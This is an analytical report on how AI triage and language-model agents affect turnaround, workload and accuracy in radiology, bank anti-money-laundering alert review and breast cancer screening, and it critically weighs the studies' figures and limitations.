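In a Singapore study, *Impact of AI-Triaged Worklists and AI-Assisted Report Generation on Radiology Turnaround Times* (Sridharan, Png and colleagues, 2026), eight radiologists reported the same 1,054 chest X-rays twice. They first worked without software, in order of arrival. After a four-week break, they worked from a list that software had sorted into critical, urgent, non-urgent and normal. For the 28 critical X-rays, median turnaround fell from 563 minutes to 19.

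Sorting can't explain most of this, because the time for normal X-rays also fell, from 672 minutes to 64, and sorting alone should have delayed them. In the second session the radiologists also had to use a tool that drafted the report from the software's findings, and the median time they spent on each X-ray fell from 2 minutes to 32 seconds. Sridharan and colleagues say they could not separate the effect of sorting from that of the drafting tool.

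The effect of sorting can still be roughly separated from the rest of the speedup. Across all the X-rays, median turnaround fell from 676 minutes to 56, about a twelfth of what it was. Reordering a fixed amount of work could not have caused that drop. Within the sorted session, critical X-rays took about a third as long as the typical one, so sorting probably made critical reports about three times faster. That is a real benefit, but far short of the thirtyfold improvement in the headline figures. Sorting did much less for the X-rays marked urgent, because they were 42% of the total and so couldn't move far up the list. Their median was 53 minutes, only 11 minutes shorter than for the normal ones.

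Faster report writing does not explain the rest either, since it made each report only about four times faster. Part of the gap may come from how the researchers measured time, which was from the start of a radiologist's session, not from when the patient had the X-ray. The first session used live lists in the department's normal routine, so it may have included interruptions or X-rays that arrived after the session had begun. The second used a stored set. The 563 minutes therefore do not measure how long critically ill patients in Singapore wait for a report.

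### Cancers in the routine pile

Moving a case forward could matter much more where a backlog lasts weeks. Aslam, Phillips and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence-Based Triage and Diagnostic Support for Gastric Biopsies*, tested software on 848 stomach biopsies from three health boards in the Welsh National Health Service. Staff sort biopsies into urgent and routine using the doctor's notes and what the doctor saw through the endoscope. Of the 40 cancers and related growths, 6 were in the routine group, where the median turnaround had been 14 to 26 working days, depending on the health board. The software flagged all 40 but also raised false alerts in 39 cases (4.6%).

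In the simulation, the six routine cancers go to the front of the pathologists' list on the first day. Nobody actually reordered the list, because the software analysed each case only after a pathologist had reported it. Reordering could also save less than 26 days, because the health boards counted turnaround from the day of the biopsy, whereas "day one" in the simulation begins once the laboratory has scanned the slide. The pathologist had mistaken one of the routine cancers for a benign ulcer, and might have made the same mistake if the case had been reviewed sooner.

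The software would have moved about a fifth of all cases up the queue, since it also flagged precancerous changes. Aslam and colleagues don't estimate how much longer the remaining patients would have waited, and several of them work for the company that makes the software. Still, finding six cancers among cases that nobody considered urgent is a better argument for triage than saving a few minutes on scans that doctors have already ordered as urgent. A trial that reordered the live list and also measured how long unflagged patients waited would show how much of the benefit is real.

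### When a bank falls behind

A delay in reviewing a flagged scan can harm the patient, whereas a delay in reviewing a bank alert mostly harms people other than the customer. Laundering alerts usually concern payments that have already gone through, and the account stays open during the wait, so the customer can go on moving money. The deadline for filing a suspicious activity report doesn't limit this wait, because it starts only after the review.

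The waiting-time formulas above work only if staff can keep up on average. If a bank gets 1,000 alerts a week and its analysts clear 900, the backlog grows by 100 a week. After a year it stands at 5,200, and a new alert waits almost six weeks for review. A customer laundering $20,000 a week would move about $115,000 in that time.

Even when the alerts are ranked, 100 a week still go unread. If analysts always take the highest scores first, they never reach the lowest-scoring tenth. This has the same effect as raising the bank's alert threshold, although no one decided that those alerts were safe to ignore.

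When delay costs money, a standard scheduling rule is to start with the case that has the highest expected cost of delay per hour of work, which is not always the case with the highest score. For example, suppose one alert has a 5% chance of being laundering, on an account that moves $100,000 a week, and another has a 20% chance, on an account that moves $5,000 a week. Leaving them for a week lets through an average of $5,000 and $1,000 of criminal money, respectively. If both take half an hour to review, the lower-scoring alert should go first. If the lower-scoring alert takes three hours instead, the other should go first, because an hour of work on it stops an average of $2,000 a week, compared with about $1,700.

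### Alerts that expire

An alert about an instant payment is useless if it waits too long for review. In Brazil's Pix system, a bank may hold a suspicious payment for up to 30 minutes during the day or 60 at night. In the simulator by Zeimarani and colleagues, a payment not reviewed by then goes through automatically. They gave the simulated bank enough alerts to keep about five analysts busy, then varied the size of the team.

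The simulation compared two rules for choosing which payments to review. The fixed rule used the same thresholds all day and blocked the highest-scoring payments outright. The queue-aware rule blocked no payments automatically, but raised its alert threshold as the queue grew. The table gives averages over ten simulated periods. Without any checks, victims permanently lost 78% of the money at stake.

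| Analysts | Fixed rule: alerts that expired | Fixed rule: money lost | Queue-aware rule: alerts that expired | Queue-aware rule: money lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2% | 13% | 1% | 22% |
| 5 | 19% | 18% | 1% | 22% |
| 4 | 59% | 29% | 3% | 24% |
| 3 | 77% | 34% | 12% | 32% |

The fixed rule is clearly better with six analysts, but the two rules do about equally well with three. The queue-aware rule's lead with four analysts may be chance, since it shrank to under two percentage points when the researchers repeated the test on ten new periods. When only payments stopped before they reached the thief's account are counted, the share of money stopped fell from 57% with six analysts to 24% with three under the fixed rule, but only from 52% to 40% under the queue-aware rule.

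In the simulation, 77% of alerts expired, which is surprisingly high. Three analysts with enough work for five should get through about 60% of it, so only about 40% of alerts should expire. A likely reason for the difference is that the simulated analysts take the oldest alert first. Once they fall behind, every alert they open is close to its deadline, and many expire during the review. Taking alerts in order of arrival may therefore waste much of an overloaded team's time when alerts have deadlines.

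Understaffing also reduced the number of legitimate payments that were wrongly refused. Under the fixed rule, a full team wrongly refused about 404 over 20 days and half a team refused 127, because the smaller team reviewed fewer alerts and so had fewer chances to make a mistake. A bank that judged its fraud checks by customer complaints might wrongly conclude that they had improved.

The simulator's median review time of six minutes is an assumption, as is the analysts' accuracy. If reviews took half as long, three analysts could do the work of six. A real bank therefore can't use the table to decide how many people to hire, but the table does show how quickly protection can fail once alerts exceed what the team can review.

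The timing of shifts mattered about as much as the size of the team. When the researchers spread the same total analyst hours evenly over the day, 52% of the fixed rule's alerts expired and victims lost 27% of the money. When they scheduled more analysts for the busy hours, 2% expired and victims lost 12%.

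## How bank staff review alerts, and how accurate they are

An analyst reviews each alert and decides whether the customer's behaviour has an innocent explanation. Usually the analyst decides it does and closes the alert. Banks know how long these decisions take but rarely find out whether the decisions were right. In a rare test against real court verdicts, experienced bank staff did no better than chance, though the test was harder than their everyday work.

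### From alert to report

In the earlier example, a customer deposited $9,400, $9,200 and $9,600 in cash within two weeks. The analyst who does the first review sees the rule that fired, the three deposits and the period they cover. In *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (anti-money laundering triage with large language models), Torres, Cheng and Hu (2026) list other information the analyst should weigh, including the customer's business and risk rating, the other parties to the payments, earlier alerts on the account, and the bank's own guidance on what each warning sign means. The analyst can then dismiss the alert, keep watching the account, or escalate the case to an investigator.

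The analyst may be able to decide from the customer's file. If it lists expected cash deposits of $15,000 a week for this takeaway, $28,200 over two weeks is unremarkable, and a shop that banks its takings every few days could easily make deposits of this size. If the expected figure is $4,000 a week, the analyst should escalate the alert.

Either way, the analyst writes down the reasons. A useful note includes the expected takings, the actual deposits and the period compared. If the analyst writes only that the activity matched the customer's profile, a colleague who reviews the note later has no figures to check.

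An investigator looks further back and more widely, checking months of payments, related accounts, the owners of any companies involved and news reports. The investigator may also ask the customer's relationship manager to find out what the money was for. If the investigator finds no credible explanation, they recommend filing a suspicious activity report.

According to *Co-Investigator AI* (Naik, Dintakurthi and colleagues, 2025), an American suspicious activity report must identify the customer, give the dates and type of activity and the bank's details, and include a written account of who did what, when, where and how. The bank must not let the customer learn of the report. FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that receives these reports, estimates that the final stages of preparing one take 25 to 315 minutes.

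The consultancy EY (2024), which interviewed banks about their monitoring, gives cost per alert as an example of an efficiency measure and the quality of suspicious activity reports as an example of an effectiveness measure. Both can improve while a bank misses more crime. If an analyst wrongly closes an alert in five minutes, the cost per alert falls, and the error doesn't affect measured report quality because no report is filed.

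### Where the 95% figure comes from

People in the industry often say that 90% to 98% of alerts are false positives. The top of that range, 95% to 98%, traces back to a 2021 report by the Centre for European Policy Studies, a think tank in Brussels. Researchers cite this figure as an upper limit without saying how many banks or alerts it covers.

Other sources add little. Torres and colleagues say that alerts rarely lead to reports, citing industry analyses and interview studies, but give no rate. In its earlier surveys, EY looked at the share of alerts that proved right, but it left the question out of its 2024 survey. Nasdaq Verafin, whose figure Sharma cites, estimates that false positives take up about 27% of financial crime teams' working hours. That figure measures staff time rather than the share of alerts that are false, and Nasdaq Verafin sells software to reduce it.

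Most alerts are very likely false. The best reason to think so is that the crimes are rare, so most flags will be wrong even when the software is good. The exact percentage is much less reliable, partly because a bank usually can't find out who is laundering money and so counts an alert as false when no report follows.

At the hypothetical bank from the first section, reviewers reported about 780 of 10,395 alerts, so by this count 92.5% of the alerts were false. The true figure was 96%. About 500 of the 780 reports were about honest customers, and the 9,615 closed alerts included 120 launderers. These two errors partly cancel out here, but they might not at other banks.

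The bank could also lower its apparent false-positive rate without catching anyone new. If nervous reviewers reported 20% of the honest customers with alerts instead of 5%, they would report 1,500 more honest customers to the authorities. The total number of reports would rise to about 2,280 and the apparent false-positive rate would fall to 78%, although the software would be no more accurate.

Closing an alert therefore means that an analyst found an acceptable explanation or had no further reason to investigate. It does not prove that the customer is innocent. A model trained on past decisions will learn to treat the 120 missed launderers as examples of honest behaviour.

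### Twelve cases with known verdicts

To test analysts' judgement, researchers need cases where the truth was later established. Ogbeide, Thomson and colleagues (2023), in *The anti-money laundering risk assessment*, used court verdicts. They wrote 12 short descriptions based on real cases, six of which had ended in a conviction for money laundering, and asked practitioners whether the descriptions were realistic. They then showed the descriptions to 80 bank employees who worked in anti-money laundering, with an average of 6.7 years' experience, and to 75 postgraduate business students with no experience in the field.

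For each case, participants said whether there was suspicious activity that might lead to a conviction for money laundering, and how sure they were, from 50% to 100%. The bank experts were right 50.1% of the time and the students 51.2%, a difference that chance could easily explain. Both groups' average confidence was about 69% to 70%, about 19 percentage points higher than their accuracy.

The experts scored low because they suspected customers equally often whether or not the case had ended in conviction. On average, 66% of them were right about the six cases that ended in conviction, but only 34% were right about the other six, where the remaining 66% wrongly said yes. The students did much the same, with 69% right on the convictions and about a third right on the rest.

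If reviewers at the hypothetical bank behaved like this, they would report 66% of both the launderers and the honest customers with alerts. Their reports would be right 3.8% of the time, the same as the alerts. Reviewing the alerts would therefore shorten the list by a third but make it no more accurate than discarding every third alert unread.

Participants' confidence was also a poor indicator of whether they were right. Ogbeide and colleagues scored each answer by squaring the difference between the stated confidence and the result, counting a right answer as 1 and a wrong one as 0, so lower scores are better. The experts scored 0.297 and the students 0.303, both worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by stating 50% confidence every time. The experts were completely certain in 11.7% of their answers, and about 65% of those were right.

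### How far to trust the result

The main problem with the test is that a conviction requires much more than suspicion. One description concerned a student who deposited about $2,200 in small notes three times a month for two months, was rude to a teller who asked about her job, and then came in less often. The test counts the 79% of experts who said yes as wrong because of the verdict. But an analyst would have been right to report her, because a bank has to report suspicion without proving a crime, and cash that a customer's occupation doesn't explain is an ordinary reason for a report.

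The innocent customers were also unusual. The researchers scored answers against trial verdicts, so a prosecutor had presumably found even the acquitted customers suspicious enough to take to court. Analysts' usual work is closer to telling a launderer from an honest business, such as a busy takeaway, which is much easier than telling the acquitted from the guilty.

The risk factors in international guidance also happened to be misleading in these 12 cases. Eight cases had high-risk markers for all three factors that banks are meant to consider: the customer, the product and the country. Only three of those eight ended in conviction, compared with three of the other four. Someone who suspected the customers in all eight and none of the others would have been right in four of the 12 cases. The experts did not follow that rule. On average, 63% of them suspected the customers in the eight high-risk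 cases and 72% suspected those in the other four. With so few cases, though, a different 12 could have produced a very different score.

Participants also had only a short description of each case, not a full case file. They couldn't look up last year's payments or ask the customer for an invoice, and such information often clears an honest person. Real analysts evidently don't judge two-thirds of their alerts suspicious, because banks would then report most alerts, and nobody in the industry says they do.

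The comparison with the students is harder to dismiss, because both groups answered the same awkward question about the same cases. If years of alert work taught people which cases end in conviction, the experts should have done better than the students, but they did not. Ogbeide and colleagues offer the plausible explanation that the authorities seldom tell banks what became of their reports. An analyst can therefore work for years without learning whether any of the customers they reported was guilty.

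The experts and students differed clearly on only one case, a firm that collected cash in Britain and sent $3.7 million abroad, mainly to Pakistan, while keeping records of who its clients were. The case ended without a conviction, and 44% of the students judged it correctly, compared with 24% of the experts. Among 12 comparisons, a gap this clear would appear by chance about 9% of the time, so the difference may be due to chance. If the difference is real, experience had made the experts more suspicious of a legitimate kind of business.

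### House rules and the fear of missing something

The same researchers later ran five short polls in LinkedIn groups for anti-money-laundering professionals, and 1,497 people took part. Of the 344 who answered a question about what most influences the quality of a risk decision, 54% chose their organisation's policy. Of the 490 who answered another, 72% said recognising listed warning signs was the most useful basis for suspicion.

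When asked what best shows that a person's view of a risk matches the real risk, 47% of respondents chose compliance with regulations, 40% chose compliance with internal policy, and at most 13% chose previous decisions. Most of them seem to judge their accuracy by whether they followed the procedure, which is understandable when they have little else to judge it by.

The researchers also interviewed nine experienced bank staff. All nine believed in reporting any transaction they did not fully understand. One would file a report even without a direct link to money laundering, to be on the safe side with the regulator. When another decided not to report, they always put a document in the customer's file that listed every check they had made.

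This caution makes sense for the analyst. A needless report takes a few hours of work, while a missed launderer can lead to a fine for the bank and a career-ending inquiry for the analyst. If an analyst considers one missed launderer as bad as 100 needless reports, reporting is the better choice whenever the chance of laundering is above about 1%. At that threshold, most reports will be about honest people, and police will have to search through them.

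Polls of volunteers and nine interviews can't establish how often fear changes a decision. Its effect clearly has limits, because analysts still close most alerts. Fear may matter most in cases that have already reached an investigator, where an unexplained payment is on record and somebody has to sign the decision to take no further action.

### When a language model prepares the case

Analysts used to assemble a case themselves before deciding on it. Language models can now do much of this work. The usual design uses an agent, a language model that can run searches and choose what to look up next. The agent collects the records, proposes a decision and writes out the reasons. It may also draft the suspicious activity report. The analyst receives a finished argument and has to check it for errors and omissions.

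Missing evidence is the harder of the two to spot. *AMLBench* (Fu, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent built on GPT-6 Astra, a recent OpenAI model, on 24 real cryptocurrency cases. The agent started from a few known transfers and had to trace the rest of the money. In the median case, 95% of the transfers it submitted belonged to the case, and it found 66% of the transfers it should have found. But in each of the three largest cases, it found less than 2%.

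In one of these cases, the theft from the cryptocurrency exchange Bybit, the agent submitted 2,085 transfers, and 94% of them were right, but the full case contained 199,518. An analyst who checked every item on the agent's list would find few mistakes and could easily assume the list was complete. The agent was limited to 50 rounds of searching, so a longer run might have found more. Some omissions were also harmless. In one smaller case, nearly all the transfers the agent saw but left out had a value of zero. There was no human investigator for comparison. Bank work also differs because a bank normally sees only its own customers' side of a payment, while a blockchain is public.

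A proposed decision causes other problems. Torres and colleagues compared several ways of deciding which alerts to escalate. They used artificial data, most of it modelled on confidential records from Spar Nord, a Danish bank.

| Method | Share of suspicious alerts escalated | Share of escalations that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78% | 18% |
| Gradient boosting | 66% | 42% |
| Graph neural network | 71% | 46% |
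| Language model alone | 60% | 31% |
| Language model with retrieved records | 73% | 49% |
| The same, with further checks | 75% | 53% |

The language model on its own did worse than the older machine learning methods. It did much better once the system fetched the relevant records, labeled each one, and required the model to cite those labels. For every 100 suspicious alerts, the fixed rules escalated 78, along with about 355 harmless ones. The full system escalated 75, along with about 67 harmless ones. For most banks, escalating about 290 fewer harmless alerts would easily justify missing three more suspicious ones, if the results held up on real alerts.

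The checks are meant to catch invented or irrelevant reasons. A program rejects any draft that cites a nonexistent record or gets an amount or date wrong, and the model has to try again. The system then changes a fact and reruns the case. If the model's explanation for escalating the takeaway is three deposits just under $10,000, removing one should at least change the explanation. When Torres and colleagues removed an important piece of evidence, the full system responded correctly 76% of the time, compared with 39% for the model alone.

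Its written reasons still need checking. When the model worked alone, 38% of its citations were to records that did not exist. The full system cut this to 2%, but in 12% of its sentences the cited record still did not support the names or figures. If these errors were independent, about 72% of ten-sentence explanations would contain at least one. They probably cluster in difficult cases, which would lower that share, but an analyst can't tell from the prose alone which explanations are sound.

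Sharma found the same weakness in a smaller test on 60 simulated payments, half of them fraudulent, that were hard for a fraud model to score. Following the fraud model's score gave the right answer in 43 cases. A language-model agent that could see the score and other evidence was right in 39. It overruled the score eight times. Six of those changes were mistakes, and the agent gave a coherent explanation for each.

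In all eight cases, the score indicated fraud, but the agent decided that the payment was legitimate because it resembled an earlier legitimate one. One was a fraudulent payment of more than 411,000 to an account that had received money from nine different senders. The agent called the score its strongest evidence but still went against it. The agent could have passed any of the 60 cases to a person but never did.

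A six-to-two split could easily be luck, and the agent used Llama 3.3, an older model well behind the best ones of late 2026. The test is therefore weak evidence of how accurate a current agent would be, but it shows why a bank should not treat a convincing explanation as a sign that the decision is correct. Neither Sharma nor Torres and colleagues tested whether human analysts would have caught the mistakes, and a recommendation may well sway the person checking it.

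### Drafts, and the time they save

Writing the report seems the safest task to give a language model, because the decision to file comes first and a person edits the text. Naik and colleagues gave case data directly to models such as GPT-4 and Claude 3. The drafts were good for simple cases. In cases with several suspects and long payment histories, the models invented events even after being told not to add anything, and correcting the drafts took as much time as the models had saved.

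Their own system, Co-Investigator AI, splits the work among several agents. One part hides personal data before it reaches an outside model, others look for particular types of crime or search the news, and another writes the draft. Another agent checks the draft against the rules before an investigator edits it. The developers say the system produces reports faster and more accurately than traditional methods, but this is a claim about their own product. Newer models may also have reduced the original problem.

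*AI for Anti-Money Laundering*, a master's thesis (Bagashvili, 2025), reports a better test of time savings, a randomised experiment with 52 of the roughly 60 anti-money-laundering staff at a Georgian bank. Everyone did four tasks, two with a language model and two without, and each half of the group used the model on the tasks the other half did without it. The design is sensible because it compares each person's work with and without the model.

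| | Without the language model | With it |
|---|---|---|
| Average time per task | 28.5 minutes | 13.8 minutes |
| Accuracy | 78.3% | 83.9% |
| Corrections needed per task | 1.23 | 0.71 |
| Satisfaction, out of 5 | 3.2 | 4.2 |

Halving the time without losing accuracy is impressive, but the result depends on the tasks. Staff reviewed a contract in Slovak, summarised a company from a document in Russian, searched for bad news about a firm, and checked the background of a person applying for an account. Language models are especially good at the first two tasks. Nobody had to decide whether an alert was suspicious, so the experiment shows that a model can help staff prepare material, but not whether it helps them judge that material better.

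The gain in accuracy is also less certain than the gain in speed. The analysis treats 104 pairs of results as independent although they came from 52 people, which makes a small difference look more certain than it is. The thesis also describes the experiment inconsistently, since its abstract mentions five tasks and two separate groups. The time saving is so large that these problems probably don't account for it.

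Among tasks done with the language model, those that took longer tended to have more accurate results, while there was no clear link without it. Perhaps the people who took longer were checking the model's answers, although some tasks may have been both slower and easier to get right. If checking is the reason, a bank that uses the average of 13.8 minutes as a target would lose part of the benefit.

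### What happens to the jobs

Reliable public figures on how many alert reviewers banks employed in 2025 and 2026 are hard to find. EY interviewed banks between October 2023 and May 2024, when the change was just beginning. Fixed rules still dominated, and 43% of the banks used machine learning to detect suspicious activity. Few used generative AI, but many were discussing using it for investigations, quality checks and report writing, mainly to save money.

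EY sells advice on such projects, and its report does not say how many banks took part. Several of the percentages (29, 43 and 86) match two, three and six banks out of seven, so the sample may have been small. The report's findings are more persuasive when they go against EY's commercial interest, such as the finding that effectiveness has not improved in line with banks' spending.

The same report describes a newer duty for experienced investigators at some banks, which is to help design narrow searches for a specific, well-understood threat. Some in the industry call this spearfishing. The work starts from intelligence about a crime instead of from an alert, and EY says banks have had success with it. About 73% of the banks had built targeted controls for complex or emerging types of crime.

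For ordinary alert work, the number of alerts that software removes is a poor guide to the number of jobs. Suppose 80 out of 100 alerts are easy and take 10 minutes each, while the other 20 take an hour each. The easy ones take 800 minutes in total and the hard ones 1,200. If software cleared every easy alert, the bank would have 80% fewer alerts but only 40% less work. By Nasdaq Verafin's estimate, false positives take up 27% of a team's hours, so removing all of them could save no more than 27%.

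If tasks like those in the Georgian experiment made up 40% of an analyst's day, halving the time they take would free only about a fifth of the day. A bank with a backlog could use that time to review alerts its staff don't currently reach. If it cut its staff by 80% because it had 80% fewer alerts, the remaining fifth of the team would have 60% of the old workload, all of it hard cases.

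## How radiologists work when software sorts the scans

More than 99% of women screened for breast cancer do not have it. Where double reading is standard, two radiologists still read every scan. Screening programmes adopt software to take over some of these readings, to catch cancers that radiologists miss, or both. How well that works depends on when the radiologists see the software's result and on who is left to notice its mistakes.

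| Arrangement | Who looks at a scan | How a cancer gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary double reading | Two radiologists, and a panel if either is suspicious or they disagree | Both miss it, or the panel dismisses it |
| Marks on every image | The usual radiologists, who also see the marks | They overlook it and it has no mark, or they dismiss the mark |
| Software as one of two readers | One radiologist, and a panel for disagreements | The radiologist and the software both miss it, or the panel dismisses it |
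| Software sets the number of readers | One radiologist for low scores, two for high scores | With a low score, one radiologist's mistake is enough |
| Software rechecks normal scans | The usual radiologists, then another look at flagged scans | They miss it and the software does too, or they dismiss the flag |
| Software clears scans | Nobody for low scores, two radiologists for the rest | With a low score, the software's mistake is enough |

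### Marks on every image

When software only adds marks, a radiologist still reads every scan and must also judge the marks, which adds work. American clinics used early computer-aided detection this way but gave it up because it did not improve radiologists' performance, according to *Impact of artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening with mammography*.

Early experiments had looked more promising. *Comparison of standard and double reading and computer-aided detection (CAD)* describes one in which 19 radiologists read 120 old mammograms, 31 of them from women who later had an interval cancer. With the software's marks, the radiologists identified the cancer in 42% of readings instead of 32%, but they also recalled 24% of the women without cancer instead of 17%. The software marked the right spot in only 16 of the 31 cancer cases and put marks on 73 of the 89 other mammograms,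 so a mark was almost useless as a sign of cancer.

In routine use, even the gain in detection disappeared. *Improving radiologist's ability in identifying particular abnormal lesions on mammograms* cites a study of 323,973 women screened between 2003 and 2009. Sensitivity was 85.3% with the software and 87.3% without it, while specificity was 91.6% with it and 91.4% without it. This comparison can't rule out a small benefit, but a gain as large as the experiment's would have been obvious.

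Newer software learns from very large collections of images and gives each scan a score that separates suspicious scans from ordinary ones fairly well. A screening programme can use that score to limit alerts to the highest-scoring few percent of scans, or to drop some of the radiologists' readings. Older software marked the scans of four in five healthy women, so it could not be used in either way.

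Software marks alone may also work better now than they used to. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* reports that in AI-STREAM, a Korean study in which one radiologist read each scan, radiologists detected 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women with the marks and 5.01 without them, and recalls did not change significantly. The result is encouraging, but the study was not a randomised trial, and the old software also did well until clinics used it every day.

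### Software as one of two readers

Software can also replace the second radiologist. It assesses each scan independently, and a panel settles disagreements in a step called arbitration. In the Swedish study ScreenTrustCAD, one radiologist and the software found 4% more cancers than two radiologists. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of values that fit the data, ran from no difference to 9% more.

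This arrangement halves the number of ordinary readings, but arbitrating disagreements can use up the time it saves. *Artificial intelligence in breast cancer screening*, a 2026 review, lists studies in which the number of scans sent to arbitration fell by 21% and others in which it rose by up to 305%. An arbitration reading takes 132 seconds on average, compared with 25 for an ordinary one, according to *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*. The table applies those times to 10,000 scans.

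| Second reader | Share sent to arbitration | Ordinary reading | Arbitration | Total | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Radiologist | 5% | 139 hours | 18 hours | 157 hours | – |
| Software | 4% | 69 hours | 15 hours | 84 hours | 47% |
| Software | 10% | 69 hours | 37 hours | 106 hours | 32% |
| Software | 20% | 69 hours | 73 hours | 143 hours | 9% |

The last two rows resemble a single study in the review that tried two thresholds. One raised the share of scans in arbitration by 15 percentage points, and the stricter one raised it by 5. A clinic could therefore lose most of its savings by choosing a poor threshold, even with good software.

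In *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*, Xi and Golden (2026) describe a British test of this arrangement with software from Google, where they both work. The test used stored scans from 45,602 women, and 22 readers working in pairs arbitrated 8,732 cases. The arrangement was about as accurate as two human readers and would have cut reading time by 36% to 44%.

In a related study, the same software on its own had done better than the first human reader and had flagged a quarter of the interval cancers that double reading had missed. Much of that advantage can disappear in arbitration, and better software will not lead to many more detected cancers if people reject the ones that are hardest to see. The panels dismissed 93 cancers that the software had correctly flagged, most of them interval cancers or cancers found at the next screening. They also removed many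 false positives, which can look much like faint cancers.

A much larger British trial has begun and will compare software with human second readers on mammograms from 700,000 women at 30 sites (Yesil, 2026, *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial*).

### The MASAI trial

The best evidence for using software to decide how many radiologists read a scan comes from the MASAI trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, Swedish researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women either to ordinary double reading or to reading with software. In the software group, one radiologist read scans that the software scored from 1 to 9, and two read those it scored 10. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists.

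If radiologists read 90% of scans once and 10% twice, they average 1.1 readings per woman instead of 2, or 45% fewer. The actual reduction was 44%. The table gives the detection rates from *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* and the other results from Gommers and colleagues, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| | With software | Double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
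| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 (1.23–1.92) | 1.76 (1.42–2.15) |
| Sensitivity | 80.5% (76.4–84.2) | 73.8% (68.9–78.3) |
| Specificity | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) | 98.5% (98.4–98.6) |

Cancer detection at screening was 29% higher with software (confidence interval 9% to 51%). The result for interval cancers, the trial's main measure, is less clear. There were 82 with software and 93 without, a difference that would often arise by chance (p = 0.41). The AusDoc headline *AI mammography cuts interval cancers by 12%, world-first Lancet study shows* nevertheless presents the reduction as established.

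The researchers designed the trial to test non-inferiority, meaning that the new method is not worse by more than a margin fixed in advance, in this case 20%. The ratio of the two interval cancer rates was 0.88, with a confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18, so the data fit anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The upper end is below 1.20, so the trial narrowly met its test. *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact* (Hall, 2026) quotes the researchers as saying that the trial was not powered to show superiority. The trial supports the claim that radiologists did 44% less reading without a rise of 20% or more in interval cancers, which is already a very useful result.

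The software group also had fewer interval cancers of the more aggressive types (43 against 59) and fewer large ones (38 against 48). These differences are encouraging, but they are small enough that they too could be due to chance.

How could sensitivity rise clearly when interval cancers did not clearly fall? The trial calculated sensitivity as the cancers found at screening divided by those plus the interval cancers:

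- with software: 6.4 ÷ (6.4 + 1.55) = 80.5%
- double reading: 5.0 ÷ (5.0 + 1.76) = 74.0% (73.8% before rounding)

Most of the improvement comes from the 1.4 extra cancers per 1,000 found at screening, since interval cancers fell by only 0.2. Random assignment should have given both groups about the same number of cancers, yet the totals are 7.95 and 6.76 per 1,000. Unless the gap is due to chance, the extra cancers would otherwise have been found at a later screening or never. Finding a cancer two years early can save a life if it is dangerous but leads to needless treatment if it is harmless. The extra cancers were mostly small invasive ones that had not reached the lymph nodes, according to Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*, so some women probably benefited, and results from later screening rounds would show how many.

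The trial also can't separate the effects of sorting and marking, because every woman in the software group got both. Removing the second reader from 90% of scans should, if anything, lower detection. The increase therefore probably came from the marks, or from radiologists looking harder at scans with high scores. A clinic that copied only the sorting might save the same amount of reading but find fewer cancers. To measure each effect, researchers would need four groups: sorting alone, marking alone, both and neither.

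Under MASAI's rule, only one radiologist reads the scan when a cancer scores 9 or less. *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* shows roughly how often this happens in Norwegian scans. The software version used in MASAI gave a score of 10 to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. A newer version gave it to 93.5%, which would have left about half as many of these cancers with only one reader. Both versions gave a score of 10 to only about 45% of interval cancers, so these cancers, which are the hardest to see, would usually have had only one reader as well.

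The MASAI trial tested one program on one manufacturer's machines for one screening round. Ignacio Miranda Gómez, a breast radiologist in Barcelona, says in Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women* (2026) that the trial's radiologists had moderate to high experience. Less experienced radiologists might do worse when only one reads each scan. Many Swedish regions have nevertheless begun to adopt the method, according to Lund University.

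### Rechecking scans that people called normal

Software can also show an alert after a radiologist calls a scan normal, but only if it rates the scan highly suspicious. German radiologists used software this way in PRAIM, a study of 461,818 women at 12 screening sites, reported in *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*. Two radiologists still read every scan, and a conference discussed any scan that either found suspicious. The software tagged about 57% of scans as normal on the radiologists' list. For the 1.5% it rated most suspicious, it showed an alert if the radiologist had seen nothing wrong.

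At least one radiologist used the software to read the scans of 260,739 women, and the alert appeared in 2,233 of these cases. Radiologists changed their assessment in 1,077 of them, which led to 541 recalls and 204 cancer diagnoses. About one alert in 11 led to a cancer diagnosis, which is a very good rate. The researchers say all 204 cancers would otherwise have been missed, but that may be an overestimate, since the other radiologist might have spotted some of them.

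PRAIM's comparison with ordinary reading is harder to interpret, because radiologists chose when to use the software. Some used the software's viewer to read the scans tagged normal, then switched to their old viewer for the rest. This put more of the cancers in the comparison group, so the researchers adjusted for the tag and for which radiologists had read each scan.

| Per 1,000 women | With software | Without |
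|---|---|---|
| Cancers found, unadjusted | 6.4 | 6.0 |
| Cancers found, adjusted | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Women recalled, unadjusted | 44.5 | 38.4 |
| Women recalled, adjusted | 37.4 | 38.3 |

The adjusted increase in detection is 17.6% (confidence interval 5.7% to 30.8%), more than twice the unadjusted increase. The adjustment also changes the difference in recall rate from an increase to a slight decrease. Some adjustment was clearly necessary, and the researchers' checks found no sign of remaining bias. But because the results depend so much on a statistical model, PRAIM is weaker evidence than MASAI, even though it included four times as many women. Some of the researchers work for Vara, which makes the software.

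The British GEMINI study used a much looser threshold. Among 10,889 women, the software flagged 1,345 whom the ordinary readers had decided not to recall. Senior readers recalled 55 of them and found 11 cancers, or one for every 122 flags (*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening*). Four of the 11 women had already been through arbitration, so a flag raised after the readers' decision can help find cancers that radiologists noticed and judged harmless, as well as ones they overlooked.

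In the French programme, a second radiologist reads only the scans that the first called normal or benign. To test whether software could choose which of these need the second reading, researchers ran it on 55,589 such scans from 2015 to 2019 (dates from the study's entry on MedPath, a trial database). It rated 76.6% of them low risk. Murphy, in *AI triage tool slashes breast cancer screening workloads by 77%*, reports 183 additional recalls and 12 cancers, one of them in the low-risk group.

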